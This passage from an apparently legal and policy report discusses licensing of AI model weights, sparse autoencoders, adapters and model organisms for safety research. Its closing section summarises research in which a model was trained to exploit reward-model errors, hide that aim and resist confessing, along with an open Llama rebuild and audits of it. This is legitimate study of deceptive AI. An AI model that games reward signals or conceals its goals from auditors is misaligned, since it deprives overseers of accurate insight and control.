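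Neither Meta nor Google explains what happens to people who already have a copy from a partner whose licence has ended. Those people presumably keep their own agreement with the developer if they accepted one. In a joint project, each organisation should therefore accept the model licence in its own name, so that a mistake by one does not leave the other without permission.

### Who owns the changes

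None of the five licences gives the model's developer ownership of a user's changes. Meta's is the most explicit. Between Meta and the user, the user owns the derivative works and modifications it makes, subject to Meta's ownership of Llama itself. This does not determine ownership between the university and its project partners, who still need their own contract.

As an exception, Meta keeps ownership of Llama derivatives made "by or for Meta". A university that fine-tunes Llama in a Meta-funded project might be working "for Meta", so its research agreement should state who owns the result. Under its older Qwen licence, Alibaba Cloud recognises the user's ownership of derivatives only if the user complies with the agreement.

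### How the terms changed

The licence terms for an artifact's base model depend on the model's exact version. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibited using any part of the models, including their answers, to train other AI models. Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1, provided that developers follow the naming rule, which also appears in the *Llama 3.2 Community License*. A dataset generated with Llama 3 in May 2024 therefore carries a restriction on training that a nearly identical dataset from Llama 3.1 does not.

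Google went further in April 2026 and released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, but earlier generations remain under the old terms. These include the models behind both Gemma Scope releases, so researchers who build on those models will have to deal with the Model Derivatives clause for some time.

Several Chinese developers moved in the opposite direction with their largest models. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares the licences of two Moonshot models. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, Moonshot added one condition to the MIT text, requiring commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. The *Modified MIT License* (Moonshot AI, 2025) otherwise keeps the usual MIT permission to use, change and sublicense.

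A year later, the Kimi K3 licence added a condition for "Model as a Service" companies, which give customers access to language models. If such a company and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement before it uses K3 or a derivative commercially. The threshold counts all revenue, not just what the company earns from Kimi. A large cloud provider that has only just begun to offer K3 may therefore need an agreement immediately, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business site Huxiu.

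Alibaba did something similar in August 2026 with the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026) reports that companies offering model access or AI work assistants need a separate licence if their revenue exceeds $50 million in twelve months. Internal use is exempt. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the rest of the licence as similar to the MIT licence, but with a credit requirement for very large products. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that the licence, unlike Llama 4's, has no explicit geographic restrictions.

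The smaller Qwen3.8-27B came out two days later under plain Apache 2.0, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is under the Community License. Qwen3.8 models are therefore released under at least three licences. Qwen directs users to the licence file released with each model's weights, which is the only reliable source for that model's terms.

The trend is not uniform. Huxiu reports that MiniMax relaxed its terms from a complete ban on commercial use for its M2.7 model to a $20 million revenue threshold for M3, and that DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro. In November, Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba had since kept the weights of its next flagship private. The licences on earlier Qwen models remain in place, but a team that built its tools on Qwen3.8-Max cannot simply move them to the successor.

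#### Why revenue rules matter to safety projects

A university can usually ignore these commercial thresholds, but its partner may be the kind of company they were written for. An AI laboratory that sells API access runs a Model as a Service business. The Community License for Flash-Next has no revenue threshold for such businesses, so even a small laboratory needs a separate licence before any commercial use.

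Internal use is exempt only if it does not make the software, its outputs or the model's underlying capabilities available to any third party. The laboratory can therefore study Flash-Next privately. If it publishes a dataset of the model's replies, it can no longer rely on the exemption and has to argue that publishing safety research is not a "commercial purpose". That argument is reasonable for a paper, but weaker if the laboratory uses the same research to improve a monitoring product. The university could publish the dataset with less risk if it has no such business.

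### Why a licence binds at all

All of this assumes that a model licence has legal force, which depends on what right the developer holds. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court held that someone who broke the conditions of an open-source software licence could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract. Google could use that rule against a stranger who ignored the Gemma terms only if copyright covers model weights.

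#### The case against copyright in weights

US copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register an image, listing his machine as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

The Copyright Office took a similar position in its January 2025 report on whether AI-generated material can have copyright. It concluded that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the output to be its author. A person can still have copyright in their own contribution, such as a creative arrangement of the material or changes to it.

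Engineers choose the training data, the network design and the measure of error, but a program sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to reduce that error. Nobody chooses the value of a particular weight, and the engineers could not say what most weights do. The weights are also functional, and copyright does not protect methods of operation. Chae and colleagues find no settled precedent but consider copyright in weights unlikely for lack of human authorship, citing work by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley.

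Thaler's case does not decide the question, because it concerned a picture and Thaler had insisted that the machine was the sole author. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this because he had raised it too late. A model developer would make a version of that argument. The Copyright Office's report does not decide the question either, because courts are free to reject its guidance and it covers what models produce, not the weights.

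#### The case for it

Developers can point out that people make many creative decisions before and during training. They select documents, write example answers and decide what behaviour to reward. Copyright protects an original selection of data even if each item is unprotected.

This selection is in the dataset, and it's much less obvious that it carries over to the weights. A comparison with software has the same weakness. Courts protect compiled programs, which a machine also produces, but a compiler translates code that a person wrote, and a training run has no human-written version of the weights to translate.

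Britain may be more favourable to developers. Under section 9(3) of its 1988 copyright act, the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the arrangements necessary for its creation. A company that organised a training run fits that description well. The company would still have to show that a file of numbers is an original literary work, and British courts have not decided how to judge originality without a human author. The government has also consulted on abolishing the rule.

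The EU database right seems less likely to protect model weights. It protects collections of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means very little without the others.

On balance, the argument against copyright in model weights is the stronger one in the United States, while the question is more open in Britain. Most model releases still contain some protected material, because people wrote the accompanying code and documentation. Someone who copies Meta's code along with the weights needs a copyright licence for the code, whether or not copyright protects the weights.

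#### Two cases about other people's works

Two European judgments from November 2025 address whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on, so they do not settle how far a model's licence reaches what is built on the model.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

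In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a regional court in Munich reached nearly the opposite result for song lyrics. OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of nine German songs from simple prompts, and the court held that the models contained copies of the memorised lyrics. This first-instance decision was not final when issued. The US Copyright Office's view is closer to the Munich court's. In its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training, the Office said that weights may infringe copyright where a model has memorised protected works.

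Neither court decided whether Stability or OpenAI owned copyright in its own weights, and weights can contain someone else's song even if they have no author of their own. But the Munich reasoning creates a risk for people who redistribute models. If Llama's weights contained a memorised novel, Meta's licence could not authorise a university to copy the novel, and Meta disclaims any promise that the model is non-infringing. A university that posts a complete fine-tuned model in Germany may therefore risk infringing copyright in memorised works, whatever the model's licence permits.

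#### If only contract remains

If copyright doesn't protect a model, its licence binds only those who agreed to it, like the terms on the ProCD telephone listings. The research partners are usually bound, because someone on the team clicked "I Accept" or used the model knowing about the terms.

Meta and Google both let people accept their model licences on behalf of an employer, and Google requires them to have the authority to do so. A doctoral student often has no authority to sign contracts for a university. If a student accepts the licence without that authority, the university may have no contract. It may then also lack clear permission if copyright does turn out to exist. It is better for the project lead to find out who can accept a licence before the first download.

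A third party may not be bound by the terms. The Gemma terms purport to apply regardless of where a person got the model, but a company that downloads a copy posted without the licence files has had no chance to read them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a US appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that a website linked to but did not bring to his attention.

In the United States, contract claims can also fail because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that resemble copyright claims. The ProCD court did not think this affected ordinary licence terms. But in 2022, the federal appeals court in New York rejected contract claims by the website Genius against Google for copying its transcriptions of song lyrics, which Genius did not own. A company accused of breaking a model licence could try the same defence. No court seems to have decided whether it works in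 a case about model weights.

This doubt gives research partners little protection. If they accepted the licence, they are the easiest people to sue, and the developer can also refuse to work with them again. The doubt also affects their own releases. A university that publishes weights for non-commercial use only may be unable to enforce that limit against a company that never agreed to it.

### When the collaboration contract promises too much

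A collaboration contract can be stricter than the model licence. For example, the partners can agree to keep a modified model private, because none of the five licences in the table requires anyone to publish one. But they cannot give each other or the public more freedom with the developer's material than the developer allowed.

Contracts commonly promise to assign everything. If the university fine-tunes Llama 4 and its contract "assigns all rights in the checkpoint" to the laboratory, the laboratory receives only whatever rights the university has in its changes. Meta still owns Llama, and the university cannot transfer its licence from Meta. If the laboratory is too large to use the standard licence, it may own changes to a model that it is not allowed to run.

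Dedicating results to the public domain has a similar limit. The members of the NIST consortium could promise not to enforce their own rights in a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, but Google made no such promise. Publishing the whole checkpoint with a public-domain notice would also break the Gemma terms, because the publisher would be telling people that they could use the model without restriction.

DeepSeek handled the issue more carefully when it trained other developers' models to imitate its own. According to Chae and colleagues, those models are subject to both the MIT licence and the terms of their base models.

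The most likely conflict is between the model licence and a grant. If a grant requires the team to publish all results under an open-source licence, and the team fine-tunes Gemma 3, it can't comply with both the grant and Google's terms. Google requires the team to impose some restrictions on fields of use, which the usual definition of open source does not allow. Google's terms probably do not excuse the team from its promise to the funder, because the team chose the model.

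The contract can avoid this by limiting each partner's promises to rights that partner can grant, and by naming the base model and its licence version in a schedule. The partners should keep a dated copy of the licence, since the developer may later change the version on its website. If a restriction blocks the planned release, they can ask the developer for written permission or choose another model.

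Changing models is much easier before the research starts. A team that has built artifacts on Gemma 3 and needs an open-source release could switch to Gemma 4, but it would have to retrain those artifacts, because Google's move to Apache 2.0 did not change the terms on anything built from the older models.

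## Sparse autoencoders and other interpretability modules

SAEs are among the hardest artifacts to classify under a model licence. Training or using an SAE requires the base model, but the SAE file contains none of the model's weights. Whether the model's licence covers the SAE depends on what training puts into that file and on how the licence defines a derivative.

### How an SAE is made

Researchers first run a large amount of text through the base model and save the activations at one point in it. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of them, or over 22 million gigabytes. Let *x* be the activations for one token (a word or part of a word). The SAE's encoder turns *x* into a much longer list of features, *f*, and its decoder uses *f* to calculate *x̂*, an approximation of *x*:

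*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and σ is a rule that sets most of the features to zero. In *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the rule keeps only the 50 or 100 largest features.

Google DeepMind filled *D* with random numbers and put the same numbers in *E*, with rows and columns swapped. Training then adjusted both tables to reduce the sum of the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* and a penalty for each active feature. Without a limit on active features, the SAE could use thousands at once, and few would mean anything to a reader.

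The finished file contains the two tables, the constants and, in Gemma Scope, a threshold for each feature. It does not include the text or the saved activations.

These tables can be very large. One of Qwen's releases, for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, has 131,072 features per layer, and the model's activations are lists of 2,048 numbers. Each table therefore has 131,072 × 2,048 weights, or about 268 million, and the two together have about 537 million. There is a file for each of the model's 48 layers, so the full set has almost 26 billion weights, compared with roughly 30 billion in the model itself. Qwen copied none of the weights in these tables from the base model, but it fitted all of them to that model's activations.

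A transcoder uses the same two steps to predict a layer's output from its input, so it does approximately the same job as the layer, whereas an SAE only describes the activations at one point.

### Copyright's test

The US copyright statute defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", and lists translations, film versions and abridgments as examples. No court seems to have applied this definition to a sparse autoencoder. The closest decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* (2024), is about business software.

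Rimini Street sold support for Oracle's PeopleSoft programs and wrote files that worked only with them. The trial judge held that this made the files derivative works. The appeals court for California and other western states disagreed, because a derivative work has to incorporate protected material from the original. A file can depend completely on a program without containing any of it.

The court relied on an older case about the Game Genie, a device that sat between a Nintendo cartridge and the console and changed a value passing from one to the other. That case held that the device was not a derivative work, even though it was useless without a Nintendo game. Researchers use SAEs in a similar way. To steer a model, they replace the activations *h* with *h* + α*d* while the model is running, where *d* is the direction for one feature and α sets the strength. Deng and colleagues, for example,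 stopped a Qwen model from mixing Chinese into an English answer by suppressing a single Chinese-language feature, without changing the model's weights.

A developer could reply that incorporation doesn't have to be literal. The same court had earlier held that extra levels for the video game *Duke Nukem 3D* were derivative works because they continued the game's story, even though they contained none of its art files. An SAE arguably captures how a model organises its concepts. But that looks more like a set of facts about the model than a story, and copyright does not protect facts. The developer would also have to show that it has copyright in the model's weights, which is doubtful.

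So an SAE is probably not a derivative work under US copyright law. Meeker's *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software* (2025) notes that the decision is a precedent only in the Ninth Circuit and did not end the case. The judges also left open which non-literal parts of Oracle's programs copyright protects.

An English court might well reach the same result. In Getty's case against Stability AI, the High Court described a model's weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory), and this description fits an SAE's weights at least as well. The reasoning is not final, because the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

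### The Gemma test

The Gemma terms matter more for SAEs than copyright does, because a researcher who downloads Gemma has agreed to them. If an SAE is a Model Derivative, its maker cannot release it under a plain MIT licence.

Training an SAE leaves Gemma's weights unchanged, so the SAE isn't a modification of Gemma. It is less certain whether the SAE is one of the "works based on Gemma". Google chose California law and the courts of Santa Clara County for disputes, and the federal court there has to follow the Rimini decision on copyright. In Rimini, the court repeated an earlier warning that "based upon", read alone, would make the definition of a derivative work "hopelessly overbroad". This helps a university argue that Google's similar words cover an SAE only if its file contains some part of Gemma.

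Google could argue that the terms list modifications separately, so "works based on Gemma" must cover something other than modifications. The university's argument seems stronger, because on the broadest reading even a paper about Gemma would be a work based on it.

The rule on imitation fits SAEs in one respect, because activations are the "intermediate data representations" it mentions. But an SAE cannot generate text, so its maker can hardly be trying to make it "perform similarly to Gemma".

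Google's best reply might be that researchers test an SAE by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's approximation and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. With a good SAE, the combined system performs close to the original. But under the terms, the question is whether the new model performs like Gemma, and in this test Gemma still does nearly all the computation.

A transcoder is closer to being a derivative under the Gemma licence because it is trained to imitate part of Gemma. A single transcoder performs like only one component, and a court could reasonably say that this is not performing like Gemma. But Google DeepMind trained a set of transcoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model, and anyone who ran the set in place of the original components would be replacing a substantial part of the model with imitations. An outsider planning a similar set should ask Google first.

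Models under Apache 2.0, such as Gemma 4 and most Qwen models, pose less of a problem. The licence's definition of derivative works excludes works that remain separable from the original, a description that fits an SAE well. Even if an SAE did count as a derivative work, the licence's conditions would be easy to meet.

### The Llama test

Meta's naming rule, which is also in the *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement*, applies whether or not the artifact is a derivative. Someone who trains an SAE on Llama's activations has clearly used Llama to train it. It is uncertain whether an SAE is an "AI model", a term the licence does not define.

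There is some evidence that an SAE counts as an AI model under Meta's Llama licences. Meta's FAQ says the restriction in the Llama 2 and 3 licences covers any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise", so Meta apparently does not limit the term to LLMs. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, published in January 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, calls SAEs "interpreter models". However, Meta probably wrote the rule to get credit on language models that learned from Llama, and an SAE doesn't fit that purpose well.

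An SAE's maker does not need to settle whether the naming rule applies, because putting "Llama" at the start of the file name is easy and would satisfy the rule if it applies.

The licence for the original Llama 3 is less clear. If the FAQ is right that it restricts training any other AI model, an SAE trained on Llama 3 could breach it, whatever the SAE is called. But Meta's licence also requires people who create AI models with Llama 3 to begin the models' names with "Llama 3", which suggests that it allows some such models. Llama 3.1 or later is the safer choice for a team that can choose.

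### Whether activations are outputs

Several of these terms treat a model's outputs specially, so it would help to know whether activations count as outputs. Google defines output as the "information content output" that results from operating Gemma, which could be read to include activations or exclude them. Activations result from operating Gemma, but they are intermediate values that the program normally discards. In the imitation rule, Google lists intermediate representations and synthetic outputs as alternatives, which suggests that it regards them as different things.

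For an SAE, it makes little difference whether the patterns come from Gemma's "operations" or its outputs, because the imitation rule covers both. Whether the rule applies depends on other factors.

Whether activations count as outputs matters more to somebody who wants to publish the activations themselves. If they are outputs, the university can publish them without the Gemma terms, just as it can publish Gemma's answers. If they are not, the only part of the definition that could cover them is "works based on Gemma". That seems an unlikely description of a table of measurements, though the terms don't exclude it. A university can usually avoid the question by publishing the text and a script, so that anyone with Gemma can reproduce the activations. It may have little choice, because the activations for 8 billion tokens at one point in Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 tebibytes.

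Meta's phrase "outputs or results" fits activations better. It could even apply to someone who has accepted the Llama licence but trains an SAE entirely on activations that another team saved. The original Llama 3 naming rule does not mention outputs or results, so that person would have a good argument that the rule did not apply to them.

### From a steering vector to a fine-tuned copy

Researchers make several other modules from activations. The table lists them in order of how closely they resemble the base model and applies the tests to each.

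| Module | What is in the file | US copyright derivative? | Gemma Model Derivative? | "Llama" in the name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | One direction, for example 2,048 numbers | No | Only on the broadest reading of "works based on" | No, because it isn't a model |
| Linear probe | One direction and a constant, used to classify activations | No | Very unlikely | Possibly |
| SAE | Two tables fitted to activations | Probably not | Probably not | Safer to include it |
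| Transcoder | Two tables fitted to a layer's inputs and outputs | Probably not | Uncertain, especially for a full set | Safer to include it |
| Natural language autoencoder | The base model's own weights after fine-tuning | Probably, if the weights have copyright | Yes | Yes |

File size is a poor guide to how easily a module can be legally separated from its model. Qwen's full set of SAEs is nearly as big as its base model but contains none of that model. An adapter for the same model could be a thousand times smaller and still be harder to separate legally.

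The answer may change as early as the probe under Meta's rule, because a probe is a very simple model, whereas a steering vector is only a list of numbers. The answer becomes doubtful at the transcoder under Google's terms. It is firmer under all three tests for the natural language autoencoder, the first of these artifacts whose file includes the base model's weights.

A natural language autoencoder has two halves, both fine-tuned from a language model. One half turns an activation into a description in words. The other turns the description back into an activation, and the closer this is to the original, the more the description captured. According to Neuronpedia, a site for exploring what models represent internally, Anthropic trained a group of these autoencoders, which are on Hugging Face under the account kitft. In kitft's *NLA Models*, the two halves for Gemma 3 27B have about 27 billion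 and 19 billion parameters, so one is a full-size version of Gemma and the other is a shortened version.

Each version has the same licence as its base model. The model card for the Gemma version, kitft's *nla-gemma3-27b-L41-av*, describes it as a derivative of Gemma 3 and applies Google's terms. kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* is under Apache 2.0, like the Qwen model it came from. Featherless, which hosts the Llama version, lists it under Llama's licence in *kitft/Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av* (2026). Only the Llama files have names that start with "Llama" instead of "nla", presumably because of Meta's naming rule.

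A fine-tuned Gemma is a modification however little it can still do, because the rule on modifications applies regardless of purpose. The module therefore falls under that rule even though, according to the Gemma card, it is no use as a general-purpose language model. That limitation would, however, be a good defence against the rule on imitation.

Combining the two kinds of module does not remove the base model's licence terms. THU-KEG's *SAEVerbalizer-27B* is a version of Gemma 3 that Meng, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned in 2026 to explain SAE features. It takes features from Gemma Scope 2 as input, which anyone may reuse with credit, but THU-KEG labels the fine-tuned weights a Model Derivative and distributes them under the Gemma terms.

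### What SAE makers have done

Outsiders who trained SAEs on Llama have reached three different conclusions about the licence:

- Goodfire applied Meta's. Its model card tells users of the Llama 3.3 70B SAE that they agree to the Llama 3.3 licence, and Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the repository with the file, has the same licence label.
- OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope*, a set of 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, has an Apache 2.0 label. The main repository contains only a description, with no weights and no licence text, so a careful user should check the repositories that hold the weights too.
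- EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, chose MIT for both EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* and EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*. Neither name starts with "Llama", so EleutherAI either doesn't regard an SAE as an AI model or didn't consider the rule.

The next table compares the main releases.

| Release | Base model's licence | Release licence | Other points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma terms | CC BY 4.0; Apache 2.0 for software | Google controls both |
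| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma terms | CC BY 4.0 | Google controls both |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 | Llama 3.3 | Goodfire removed toxic features |
| OpenMOSS, Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 | Apache 2.0 label | Name starts with "Llama" |
| EleutherAI, two sets | Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 | MIT | Names start with "sae" |
| Qwen-Scope | Apache 2.0 | A licence labelled "qwen" | Warning about non-research use |
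| Natural language autoencoders | Llama 3.3, Gemma terms or Apache 2.0 | Same as the base model | Contain fine-tuned base weights |

Goodfire's choice does not prove that Meta's licence applies to SAEs. A company that builds tools for other developers' models has good reasons to be cautious, and the Llama licence is a natural default. Meeker describes a similar pattern with Linux add-ons. For decades, their developers could reasonably argue that Linux's licence did not extend to separate add-ons, but most used it anyway, largely because the Linux community expected it. If most SAE makers copied Goodfire, the legal question could matter much less in practice, even if no court ever answered it.

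#### Qwen-Scope's extra restriction

Qwen-Scope is unusual because the SAEs have stricter terms than the models. Qwen's open-weight Qwen3 models are under Apache 2.0, according to the project description quoted in *license_link points to a missing LICENSE file (404)*, a Hugging Face user's complaint about a related model. The missing file shows why it is important to check that the licence behind a label exists. Qwen-Scope's label also isn't enough to establish which terms apply, because Alibaba has used several licences with Qwen's name on them.

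The model card also prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities", or to produce and spread harmful content. Anyone who breaks this rule automatically loses permission, and the project's owner has final authority to interpret the rule.

*Qwen-Scope* presents SAEs as practical tools for improving models, and one of its examples is suppressing the Chinese-language feature. But a company that did this in a product would arguably be interfering with the model's capabilities for a purpose other than research. A university has less to worry about, although it should be careful about steering a model into writing hateful text and publishing the results.

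The restriction does not come from the base model, so an outsider can avoid it by training a new SAE. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) is under Apache 2.0, and collecting the activations and training on them took about four hours. *REINS-SAE*, a set of SAEs for smaller Qwen3.5 models, states that its files do not include the base models. A similar statement would be useful in any SAE release, so that users know they need separate permission for the model.

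#### Why Google's choice proves little

Gemma Scope is the most tempting precedent for an outsider. Google's older Gemma models have restrictive terms, but Google released the Gemma Scope SAEs for those models under CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use and adapt them with credit. This makes it look as though Google accepts that an SAE is not a Model Derivative.

But Google could have done this even if an SAE were one, because the duty to pass on the Gemma terms falls on people who need Google's permission, and Google doesn't. The licence file, Google DeepMind's *gemma-scope / LICENSE* (2024), names DeepMind Technologies Limited as copyright holder, while the Gemma terms come from Google LLC. The two are separate companies in one group, so they can presumably settle such matters between themselves. The Gemma Scope paper notes that Gemma 2 has a different licence but doesn't discuss whether that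 licence would have applied to someone else's SAEs.

A university that had trained its own Gemma SAE could cite Google's open release of Gemma Scope as a sign that releasing such SAEs does Google no obvious harm, or cite it when asking for written permission. The university can also adapt a Gemma Scope SAE with confidence, because it has a licence for that file. It still needs Gemma, under the Gemma terms, to run the adapted SAE.

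### Who may release an SAE trained on a partner's model

Suppose the university trains an SAE on the laboratory's own model. The answer then depends mainly on the ownership rule in their contract.

If each partner owns what it creates, the university may release the SAE under any licence it chooses, as long as it follows the contract's notice and confidentiality rules. If the model is closed, the confidentiality rules alone may block the release. The laboratory may jointly own the SAE if its engineers collected the activations.

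If the laboratory owns all results, only the laboratory can release the SAE, unless the contract gives the university an express right to publish. A clause that gives the laboratory every result related to the use of its background IP has the same effect. Because the laboratory also owns the model, it can then choose almost any licence, as Google did.

If the partners jointly own the copyright in the SAE, either could license it to the public in the United States, but both would have to agree in Britain. Copyright may not cover an SAE's weights, however. If it doesn't, whether either partner may release them depends on the confidentiality clause.

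If nobody owns the results, as in the original NIST consortium, either partner may publish once the agreement's timing rules allow it. But the university would have needed permission to train the SAE, because that agreement prohibits reverse engineering a member's model.

When the partners downloaded the base model from a third party, these rules only determine which partner may act. If the laboratory owns an SAE trained on Llama 3.3, it has to consider Meta's naming rule, just as the university would if it owned the SAE.

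The partners can avoid most of this by setting terms for each kind of module in the contract. They could let the university publish steering vectors, probes, SAEs and transcoders trained on the laboratory's model, but require consent for anything that contains fine-tuned copies of the model's weights, such as a natural language autoencoder. If the laboratory is worried about particular features, it could ask the university to remove them instead of withholding the whole file. Goodfire removed the toxic features from its Llama SAE and offers them to safety researchers on request. In the Qwen example, a feature is one row of *E*, one column of *D* and one constant, so removing it would take out 4,097 numbers and leave the other 131,071 features intact.

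## Model organisms and fine-tuned weights

A model organism is an altered version of the base model, whereas an SAE leaves the base model unchanged. Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. To make a model that flatters people, they might collect a few thousand conversations in which an assistant flatters the user, then adjust the weights until the model answers the same way. They can then publish the complete model, a small file of the changes to the weights, or only the training data and instructions.

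### Three ways to share a fine-tuned model

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the base weights fixed and trains an adapter. Suppose one table of weights in the model, *W*, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 numbers. A table of changes, Δ, would normally need just as many. LoRA instead builds Δ by multiplying two narrow tables:

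Δ = *BA*

In a rank-16 adapter, *B* has 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each contains 131,072 numbers, so the adapter stores 262,144, which is 0.39% as many as *W* contains. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but makes the file larger. A rank-256 adapter stores 6.25% as many numbers as *W*.

cds-jb's *Spillover model organism* is a rank-16 adapter of this kind for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. Its maker trained one bad habit into the model in a narrow area, to measure how far the habit spreads to nearby topics.

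Anyone with the base model can load an adapter alongside it, or calculate *W* + *BA* once and save the result as a merged model. One AuditBench adapter for Llama 3.3 70B takes up 3.31 GB, while PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files* lists 30 weight files for the model itself, most larger than 4 GB. A team with one copy of Llama can therefore test dozens of model organisms by swapping adapters, and can remove the adapter to see how the original model would have answered.

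| Form | Base weights in the file? | What the recipient also needs | Main legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged weights | Yes | Nothing but a computer that can run the model | The model licence covers the whole file |
| Adapter | No | The base model | Copyright may not treat it as a derivative, but the model licence may still apply |
| Data and recipe | No | The base model and enough computing power to train it | The model licence mainly affects whoever does the training |

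### Whether an adapter is a derivative

Merged weights are the simple case. LoRA usually leaves some of a model's weights unchanged, such as the table that turns words into numbers, so a merged file contains exact copies of those weights and altered copies of the rest. If copyright covers the base weights at all, the merged model is a derivative work. It is a Model Derivative under the old Gemma terms either way.

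An adapter contains none of the base weights. Training normally starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, and adjusts both based on how the combined model performs. The final numbers depend on the base model but are not copied from it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*, that dependence is not enough to make a work derivative, so an adapter is probably not a derivative work under US copyright law.

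The argument is weaker for an adapter than for an SAE, because an SAE describes a model, while an adapter consists of instructions for changing one and has no other use. A developer could compare an adapter to the extra levels for *Duke Nukem 3D*, which contained instructions for using the game's own art. No court seems to have decided which comparison fits an adapter. In any case, anyone who merges the adapter into the base model makes an altered copy of that model and needs the developer's permission.

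The model licences give different answers:

- Under the Gemma terms, an adapter is very likely a Model Derivative, because it consists entirely of modifications to Gemma. Its maker could reply that nothing is modified until somebody loads the file, but that seems too clever to rely on.
- Under the Llama 3.3 licence, the duty to pass on the agreement covers Meta's materials and derivative works, so an adapter on its own might escape it. The naming rule is harder to avoid, because the maker has plainly used Llama to fine-tune a model.
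- Apache 2.0's exception for separable works arguably covers an adapter, but a publisher may as well follow the licence's light conditions anyway.

Attaching the upstream licence to an adapter usually takes little effort and avoids an argument over whether it is required. It becomes a problem only when a grant or partner requires an open-source release that the upstream terms do not allow.

### The auditing game and its open rebuild

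Anthropic's auditing-game model shows why a team might publish a second version of a model organism instead of the one it studied. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a secret aim and then asked other researchers to find it.

The aim was to please reward models, the automated graders that imitate human judgement during training. The team invented 52 errors that such graders supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on made-up articles, memos and paper abstracts describing these errors, then used example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it to resist questions designed to make it confess. The finished model exploited the remaining five errors too, which suggested that it had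 learned a general aim rather than just 47 separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data all found the problem. The fastest needed one person and 90 minutes. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, had only API access and failed after more than 70 hours of combined work.

One of the successful teams in practice used only the model's replies and its training data, not its weights. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary text search could have located the incriminating documents. In this game, the data seems to have mattered more than the weights. A contract that gives outside auditors access to a model but not its training data may therefore leave out the more useful of the two.

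#### What changed in the rebuild

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so publishing the altered version would have meant publishing Claude. In December 2025, *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* announced a substitute built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Its makers wanted more model organisms to be publicly available, so they released the model and its training data.

They reused the original invented documents, but replaced the example answers and reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. The favoured answers exploited more of the graders' supposed errors. A further round of DPO taught the model to hide its aim. The team trained a separate rank-256 adapter at each stage and added the adapters together at the end.

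The open release soon allowed work that would have been impossible on the private original. *When are concealment features learned* used the adapters from all three stages and compared 3,573 pairs of answers in which the model either concealed its aim or confessed. An earlier analysis of those pairs had found 43 SAE features that were consistently more active during concealment. At least one was absent in the base model, so training had apparently created it. Nobody outside the team could have compared the stages if the makers had published only a merged final model.

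But the rebuild isn't the same experiment on a different model. It differs from the original in at least three ways that could affect what researchers learn from it:

- It keeps its secret better. Asking the original to write the user's side of a conversation exposed information about the graders in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to complete a description of an AI assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama version.
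- The evidence for a general aim is weaker. When the researchers described a new grader error in a news article, the Claude version became noticeably more likely to exploit it over the course of training, by 11 percentage points relative to the preferences of other people or organisations. The Llama version showed only a small difference, within the range of chance.
- Nobody ran an auditing game on it. The team found an SAE feature that was active when the model exploited the errors, but does not know whether this would have helped an auditor who had not been told the answer.

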